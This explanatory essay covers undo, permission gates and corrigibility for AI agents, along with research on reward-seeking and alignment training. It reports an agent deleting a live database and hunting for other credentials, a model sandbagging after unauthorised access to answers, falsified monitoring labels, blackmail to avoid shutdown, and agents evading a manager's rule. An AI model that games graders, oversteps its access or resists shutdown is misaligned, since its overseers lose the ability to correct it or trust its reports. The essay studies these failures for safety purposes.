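Claude Code sorts actions more simply. In the design Anthropic described before making its automated classifier the default, tools that only read or search run without being checked. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the programmer can review them through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere, unless the user has written a narrow rule that allows them.

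This is a sensible place to draw the line. Version control shows which lines changed, and Claude Code's own checkpoints save most of the exempt edits. The checkpoints miss changes made by shell commands, but those commands go through the check. The exemption makes sense only if the project is under version control and somebody reviews the changes, since an edit may contain an error that causes no visible failure.

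The classifier's mistakes also show that knowing whether an action can be undone isn't enough to decide whether to allow it. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it.

### Making permanent actions wait

Some designs try to reduce the number of permanent actions instead of only labelling them. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving the system's state before every destructive action. This works for systems the operator controls, but not for sent emails or other companies' services, for which the paper recommends human approval. Another option is to delay the permanent part of an action.

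When an agent drafts a message instead of sending it, nothing permanent happens until the user sends it, and the user can judge the actual text rather than a description of it. However, somebody has to read and send every draft, which makes drafting a form of prior approval.

Delayed sending saves this work, because the message goes out by itself unless someone cancels it, but every correct message arrives late. Suppose 5% of an agent's messages are wrong, each wrong message wastes an hour of other people's time, and the user cancels 40% of the wrong ones during a ten-minute delay. The delay then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × 60 = 1.2 minutes per message. That is probably worthwhile for a weekly summary, but not for an answer that ten people are waiting for. The 40% figure may also be optimistic, because the people most likely to spot a mistake, such as the manager's colleagues who may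 know which budget is final, don't see the message until the delay is over.

Soft deletion hides a file immediately and erases it later, as the shared folder's bin does. Until then, the file takes up storage. If a team deletes 100 gigabytes a week and has to keep deleted files for nine months because errors come to light slowly, it will be storing about 3.9 terabytes of unwanted files. Soft deletion also keeps information that somebody may have had good reason to erase.

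With a staging copy, the agent does the whole job on a duplicate, and someone applies the result to the original afterwards. *Cordon* (2026) uses a similar boundary, collecting a task's changes and pending effects before anything irreversible happens. An early check can block an action before it does damage, while a later one can examine more of what the agent did but may come too late unless the effects are held back. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) also holds irreversible effects until the related work is ready to become final, and its software adds only microseconds to each call.

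The larger drawback of staging is the time it takes people. If the original changes while the agent works on the copy, someone has to combine the two. A test copy may also fail to reproduce problems that occur in the real system. And the copy protects the original only if the agent can't reach the original. At PocketOS, an agent working in the staging environment deleted the live database. Actions also still need labels when their effects are held back, since Atomix protects only irreversible actions that somebody has classified correctly.

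A payment hold reserves money without transferring it. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. The total exceeds the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. If the agent had placed temporary holds on both, it could have added up the prices before paying for either. During a hold, the customer can't spend the reserved money elsewhere, and if the hotel also holds the room, it can't sell that room to anyone else.

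Some actions have no provisional form. In a negotiation, an agent can't learn how the other side will react without making an offer.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse the output", as far as is appropriate and proportionate. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Overseers will also have to be able to interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

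This duty does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, sets new dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product-safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

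Someone who can reverse a system's output can't always reverse its effects. For example, a recruiter may overturn a system's rejection of an applicant only after the job has gone to someone else. Article 14 allows for later correction, but it also requires a check before action when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

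The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law for US states by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, lets people cancel the effect of some mistakes they make when dealing with another person's "electronic agent". The Act uses this term for any program that acts without a person reviewing each step, such as an online shop's ordering system. The right applies if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must also report the mistake promptly once they learn of it, follow reasonable instructions to return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from it. The rule is in section 10 of the Act, which the Arizona Legislature enacted in nearly the same words as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*.

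The rule helps a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100, but not a manager whose own agent orders 1,000. The official comments treat an agent's error as a system error and leave it mainly to the general law of mistake. Under the Act, an electronic agent's actions bind whoever uses it by default, even if nobody reviewed them. A shop can also satisfy the correction rule by showing a confirmation screen, which people often click through. Neither law gives the user of an ordinary office agent a general right to take back what the agent did.

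### The same action in different settings

Zhai and colleagues propose a reversibility ratio based on the assumption that a task's tools determine how far people can undo it. This assumption holds for many tools that only read and many that send messages. For the tools in between, the same action can be harmless or permanent. When Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text, reopening the tabs restored text in plain text boxes in Chromium and Firefox but not Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

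A gate can deal with some of this variation by reading the action's arguments. A database tool may count rows or delete a table, and the command usually shows which. Waghmare and Sufi sensibly recommend that rules recognise specific safe forms, instead of treating anything without an obviously dangerous word as safe. But the arguments don't show whether the bin works, whether an earlier step shortened how long it keeps files, whether a backup is stored with the original, or whether a colleague has edited the file since.

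Wrong labels matter as much as unnoticed errors. In the folder example, a wrong deletion loses an hour if nobody notices it, or if somebody notices at once but the bin turns out to be switched off. If the "restorable" label is wrong one time in ten, the confidence the agent needs therefore rises from 20% to 76%, the same increase as when people missed one error in ten. If people also miss one error in ten, the agent needs 86% confidence.

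Labels alone are therefore not enough for deciding which changes an agent may make freely. They work better as a list of conditions that the gate tests just before the action. For the folder agent's deletions, the gate could confirm that the bin is on and keeps files for thirty days, and that the manager can restore them. Before any later undo, it could check whether someone has changed the file since. If a test fails or the gate can't run it, the agent should ask. This takes more work than labelling each tool, but it's needed only for the few kinds of change that an agent makes often. The message to the team can wait for approval instead.

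## What an agent must still get right before deployment

Even if every label were right and anyone on the manager's team could return any file to any earlier state in a second, the team would still depend on the agent. People use undo only when they have a reason to, and that reason often comes from the agent's reports. Undo also relies on records that the agent may be able to change, and it can't call back anything that has left the folder. The argument's fifth premise, that the agent does not hinder noticing or reversal, therefore sets a minimum for up-front alignment that better undo cannot lower.

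The agent must recognise actions that nobody can undo, report truthfully what it did, leave records and restore points intact, and accept correction without working around it. It can fail at any one of these while doing the other three perfectly.

Suppose an agent needs approval for every message it sends. Its manager asks it to record which budget is final, so it adds a note to a calendar entry, and the calendar software emails the note to everyone invited, including a client. The agent lists the change in its report, keeps a complete log and stops as soon as the manager objects. But it had treated the note as an edit rather than a message, so it didn't ask for approval, and the client has already read the figures.

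An untruthful report can make a working undo useless. Suppose the agent moves the eleven files to the bin and writes that it removed eleven identical copies, although it compared only their names. The manager has no reason to open the bin before it empties after thirty days. This agent may just have been careless, but some cases look deliberate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a safety report by Anthropic. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

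An honest agent can still destroy what people need to undo mistakes. If it deletes a folder's old snapshots to free disk space, nobody can reverse last week's mistakes, even if it reports the deletion accurately. An agent can also make records false without deleting them. In one of Anthropic's published case studies of frontier models, a model falsified AI-monitoring labels.

Finally, suppose the agent tidies the folder every night, and the manager tells it to stop deleting files that contain comments. It obeys by removing the comments before deleting the files. It logs and reports all of this, and every morning somebody restores the files. This fully reverses each night's deletions, but the manager still hasn't corrected the agent's behavior. The agent at PocketOS similarly worked around an obstacle by looking for other credentials when its own didn't work.

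Developers can secure some of this without relying on the agent. They can keep backups under an account that it can't use, and logs that it can add to but not edit. The gate can send its own notice of what happened. These measures protect the records well but the report only partly. They do much less to ensure that an agent recognizes a calendar note as a message or understands what the manager meant by the rule about comments.

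### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition of a corrigible system. Such a system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least tells the programmers about them. It also preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or creates other systems. For example, a corrigible agent clearing out a folder would not hand the deletions to a subagent that ignores the stop button.

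This covers truthful reports, intact records and acceptance of correction, but it doesn't clearly cover recognising irreversible actions. An agent that accepts every correction could still send a message without recognising that it can't be undone.

Soares and colleagues asked why a capable agent might not be corrigible by default. They considered agents that choose whatever gives the highest expected score on some measure of success. Such an agent usually scores better if it keeps running with its present goal, so it has a reason to avoid being stopped or changed, even if it knows its programmers meant to give it another goal. Programmers could give the agent points for shutting down when someone presses a shutdown button, but the number of points is hard to get right.

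Suppose finishing the job scores 10, shutting down on request scores 4, and there is an even chance that the manager presses the button. If the agent leaves the manager alone, it scores 7 on average. If it can reduce the chance of a press to 10% by reassuring the manager, at a loss of one point from the job, it scores

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5

so it has a reason to mislead. Raising the score for shutdown to 14 creates the opposite problem. Leaving the manager alone now scores 12, but behaving badly enough to raise the chance of a press to 90%, again at a loss of one point, scores 13.5. At exactly 10, both kinds of manipulation score less than leaving the manager alone.

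Balancing the scores in this way makes the agent indifferent to the button but doesn't make it want the button to work, so it gains nothing by repairing a broken one. Soares and colleagues examined several such schemes and found none that met all their conditions. They also rejected penalizing the agent for deception, because it would then have a reason to look for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The agent that strips out comments before deleting files gets around the manager's rule in a similar way.

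These results concern agents that maximise an explicit score, and nobody writes such a score into an agent based on a language model, so they are better read as a warning about what training should not reward. Soares and colleagues also said that people could simply stop and modify the AI systems of 2015. This is still true of a folder agent, provided somebody notices a reason to stop it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was more hopeful. He argued in 2017 that an agent can be corrigible without knowing exactly what people value. With even a rough understanding of its overseers, it can predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. An agent that acts on those wishes will also help them find and repair its other faults, since it can tell that they want its understanding to improve. Developers could then start with an agent that is good enough and improve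 it step by step.

Repeated correction removes only the faults that people can see. Suppose an agent has 100 kinds of fault, and each round of correction removes 30% of the visible ones. If all are visible, about 3 remain after ten rounds. If the agent's reports hide 10 of them, about 12 or 13 remain, and further rounds can never bring the total below 10. Christiano's process can therefore tolerate an agent that is wrong about many things, as long as it reports accurately. He accepted that corrigibility learned in training may fail in unfamiliar situations, and proposed dealing with that separately.

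### An agent that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a reason an agent would want to keep its off switch. In the paper's model, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

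Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot waits, a person who judges perfectly allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by waiting because the person's decision gives it information it lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

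People make mistakes, however. If the person gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

If the person's error rate *e* is 0.4, the expected value of waiting falls to 2, the same as acting at once. Above that rate, the robot does better by ignoring the person. In general, if good and bad outcomes are equally large and the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p* ≥ 0.5, waiting is better than acting at once when *e* < 1 − *p*. So the robot should defer as long as it thinks the person is wrong less often than the robot itself is.

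This makes an overconfident agent dangerous. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 but the agent puts it at 0.97, and the person errs 10% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9.4 and waiting 8.7, so it bypasses the person. In fact, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5. Earlier calculations showed that good undo makes an agent's bad estimates less harmful, but this only helps if the agent leaves the undo in place. An agent that badly overrates its own judgement has less reason to do so.

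"The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car as a person whom a machine should ignore. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But an agent might wrongly conclude that it should ignore its user too.

Real reviewers make one kind of mistake more often than the other. If a reviewer lets through 86% of bad actions, as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did, but never stops a good one, waiting is worth about 2.5, still more than the 2 that acting is worth. Waiting becomes worse than acting only if this reviewer also stops more than about 9% of good actions. Careless approval gives little protection, but in this model an agent's reason to go around people comes mostly from being stopped wrongly.

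Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err less as the stakes rise. Under their formula, a person who errs 27% of the time when 10 points are at stake errs less than once in 20,000 decisions when 100 points are. The testers' record is hard to reconcile with this. The model depends on people being able to see what an action is worth, which somebody who clicks through without reading can't do.

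Making the agent as unsure as possible doesn't solve the problem, because an agent with no idea what its user wants can't choose a sensible action to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance between too much certainty and too little. In the game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. The folder agent has plenty of other sources, including everyone's files. A later version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), shows that the person has no incentive to lie in messages to the robot, but those messages can still be mistaken.

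The same arithmetic applies to later correction. An agent that acts and leaves a perfect undo available gets +10 if the action was good and 0 if the person reverses it, for an average of 6. An agent whose only aim is to do what its user wants, and that is properly unsure what that is, therefore has a reason to protect the bin, the log and the undo button. This doesn't establish whether training produces such an agent.

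### Using corrections as a reward

When a user undoes an agent's action, something was probably wrong, and agents with good undo will give developers many of these signals. A developer could train on them directly through reinforcement learning, giving the agent a reward of 1 for each action the user leaves in place and 0 for each one the user undoes.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0 for each action the user undoes and 1 for every other action. An error that nobody notices then gets the same reward as a correct action. If a share *x* of actions is wrong and users notice and undo a share *d* of those, the average reward is 1 − *xd*. The agent can raise it by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to notice.

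| Agent | Actions that are wrong | Errors noticed and undone | Average reward | Actions that are wrong and stay in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 60% | 0.94 | 4% |
| Makes half as many errors | 5% | 60% | 0.97 | 2% |
| Makes errors half as noticeable | 10% | 30% | 0.97 | 7% |

The two trained agents earn the same reward, although one has halved the lasting damage and the other has nearly doubled it. A developer watching only the rate of undos would see the same improvement in both.

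The agent needs no plan to deceive anyone for this to happen. Confident summaries, or changes in places where users seldom look, only have to lead to fewer undos. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for how fast such habits spread under GRPO, a training method in which a model attempts the same task several times and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. In each batch of training,

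growth of a behaviour = learning constant × π × *A*

where growth means the change in the logarithm of the behaviour's weight, π is the share of attempts that show it and *A* is how far those attempts score above average. A habit of vague reporting that appears in 2% of attempts, with an advantage of 0.5, initially grows as fast as a habit of careful checking that appears in 20% with an advantage of 0.05. The report also found that changes to the reward accurately predicted how far training suppressed misbehaviour. So the problem is reparable, if developers can detect the behaviour they want to suppress.

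A behaviour can spread even when nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulated policy trained with a reward that depended only on the quality of an action. Some actions also had a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. An agent might likewise pick up a confident tone because confident reports happened to accompany good work during training, and then keep that tone when its work is bad.

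### Agents that work for the grader

A more capable agent may go further and work out what its grader (whatever scores its output, usually another program) will reward. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward by doing something the designers didn't intend. A model that considers cheating on a test but solves the problem properly because it decides the grader would detect the cheating is seeking reward without hacking it, and it behaves well only as long as it expects to be checked.

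OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described reward hacking as early as 2016, in an agent that put collecting reward signals ahead of other measures of success. Reward-seeking is harder to measure, because when the grader rewards doing the job, a model aimed at pleasing the grader behaves identically to one aimed at doing the job. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by training two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, which changed what each copy believed. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

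One experiment tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model taken from different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, without safety training. A late version broke a promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24% respectively, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended more to follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers on matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use.

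The late version was honest most of the time when it thought honesty would be rewarded. This worries Højmark and colleagues. The usual way to fix bad behavior is to find cases where it appears and train against them, but a model that correctly predicts what the grader wants gets full marks in those cases too. Training may then teach it only when to behave well. In the shared folder, such an agent would be careful with the files that the manager opens every day and might be careless with the rest. Undoing its visible mistakes would help it learn which files the manager checks.

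The evidence on whether this is common is mixed. These were unfinished versions of one company's model, and their beliefs came from documents the researchers had made up. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which analyses a wider family of such motives, considers them far from certain to arise, partly because developers have techniques that help well-intentioned behaviour score nearly as well.

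The kind of training may explain some of the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, while a trick suited to one environment doesn't carry over to the next. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and makes the same prediction for training with a fixed amount of computing. This is awkward for developers, because agents need varied training to handle many kinds of work.

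Developers can still learn from corrections if they also audit some of the actions that users leave alone. Suppose they audit a share *s* of those actions and deduct a penalty *F* for each hidden error they find. A hidden error then earns 1 − *sF* on average, so *F* must be at least 1 ÷ *s* for it to earn no more than an error the user undoes. If they audit 2% of actions, the penalty must be at least 50 times the ordinary reward. If the auditors recognise only 45% of the hidden errors, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did with silent defects, it must be at least about 111 times. Any kind of error the auditors never recognise would still earn as much as correct work, whatever the penalty.

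When penalties are large, an agent should lose much less reward for a mistake it admits than for one an auditor finds, or honest reporting will lower its reward. If the agent can predict which actions developers will audit, large penalties may also teach it to be careful only with those. Corrections are probably most useful for showing developers where an agent goes wrong, and relying on them alone to judge whether it acted correctly is probably the riskiest way to use them.

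### Written rules and how far they carry

Developers also write down how they want models to behave. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* explains that Anthropic uses the principles in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should act, to generate training data. This doesn't guarantee that the finished model will follow those principles.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should take special care over potentially destructive actions, because mistakes can spread further when an agent works alone and because pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. At other times, Claude should look for ways to keep working, for example by making its choices clear and reversible. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model should control the side effects of its work and tell users about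 them. Both rules resemble the division of labour that the argument from undo recommends, but an agent can apply them only if it recognises what is destructive or what counts as a side effect.

Experiments from 2026 give mixed results on how well such rules carry over to new situations. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to fix this. Training older Claude models on cases like those in the test improved their results on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice looks quite unlike resisting shutdown. Training on documents about the constitution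 and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found something similar by another method. Before the usual alignment training, they trained models on invented documents that discussed the rules the models were meant to follow. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which rules the documents had described. This suggests that examples of good behaviour teach a model more reliably if it has already learned the rules they illustrate.

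The December *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned attempts by Claude and other AI systems to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The update also notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to check an agent's report against its thinking.

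These findings are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found a kind of training that carried over to one very different test, while Lindsey was describing alignment training in general. Lindsey's more cautious finding matters more to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, because a user's folder will differ from the training examples in ways nobody planned. An agent that has learned never to delete a live database may not recognize that shortening a bin's retention period can do the same kind of harm.

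Tests before deployment should include actions that are harder to undo than they look. A developer could check whether the agent notices that adding a calendar note sends an email, or whether it protects a backup whose name doesn't identify it as one. Another test could let the agent make an early mistake that the user is unlikely to find, then check whether the agent reports it even when doing so is embarrassing.

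### Whether the first serious failure can be corrected

All this assumes that when an agent fails at one of the four requirements, developers can find out, retrain it and try again. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this won't hold for sufficiently capable AI, because people can learn from failures only while the AI is too weak to prevent them from correcting it. Once an AI is strong enough, a failure means that it stops them, so they don't get a second attempt. The methods that worked on weaker systems must then work the first time on one that, unlike them, can prevent correction.

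OpenAI defended the opposite approach in its 2025 statement on safety and alignment. It had once expected a single decisive moment in the development of advanced AI, but now described a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, developers can make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and releasing systems step by step gives society time to adapt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached a related conclusion the same year in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that AI spreads through the economy at the pace that people and institutions change, and that a system's capability in the laboratory does not by itself give it power in the world. They therefore recommended resilience, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it when nobody can predict exactly what will go wrong.

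Both sides can accept that a failure which ended people's ability to correct AI would be final. They disagree about whether earlier, recoverable failures will reveal the important faults first. OpenAI expects each system to be similar enough to the next for its faults to be informative. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of enough of the world that a faulty system can't put itself beyond correction. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both expectations.

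Some recent work supports fixing faults along the way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced each fault, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had practised on. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. People could learn a great deal from a series of small failures if they can repair faults this quickly and the repairs carry over to larger models.

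However, Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public benchmarks already measured them. They used a benchmark, not a fallible person's judgment, to determine whether each repair had worked. Reward-seeking is much harder to detect with a test, since a model that anticipates its grader passes. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), by a researcher at Anthropic, argues that most current models seem pretty well aligned, but that this does not settle what will happen with future ones.

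The break-ins by Anthropic's models fit either account. The company found and disclosed them, as defenders of gradual deployment would expect, but it missed one for months. Those models were not trying to hide, so a more capable system that did try might take longer to find.

The dispute matters little for an agent that tidies a folder, because somebody else controls its permissions, backups and off switch. It matters more as agents take over correction itself, for example by running a company's backups, reviewing other agents' logs or helping to train their successors. If such an agent fails to report honestly or accept correction, the fault affects the systems that people would use to discover it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument applies there in a small way even without a superintelligence, because an agent that can delete both the data and the backups can already make a mistake that leaves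 people no second attempt.
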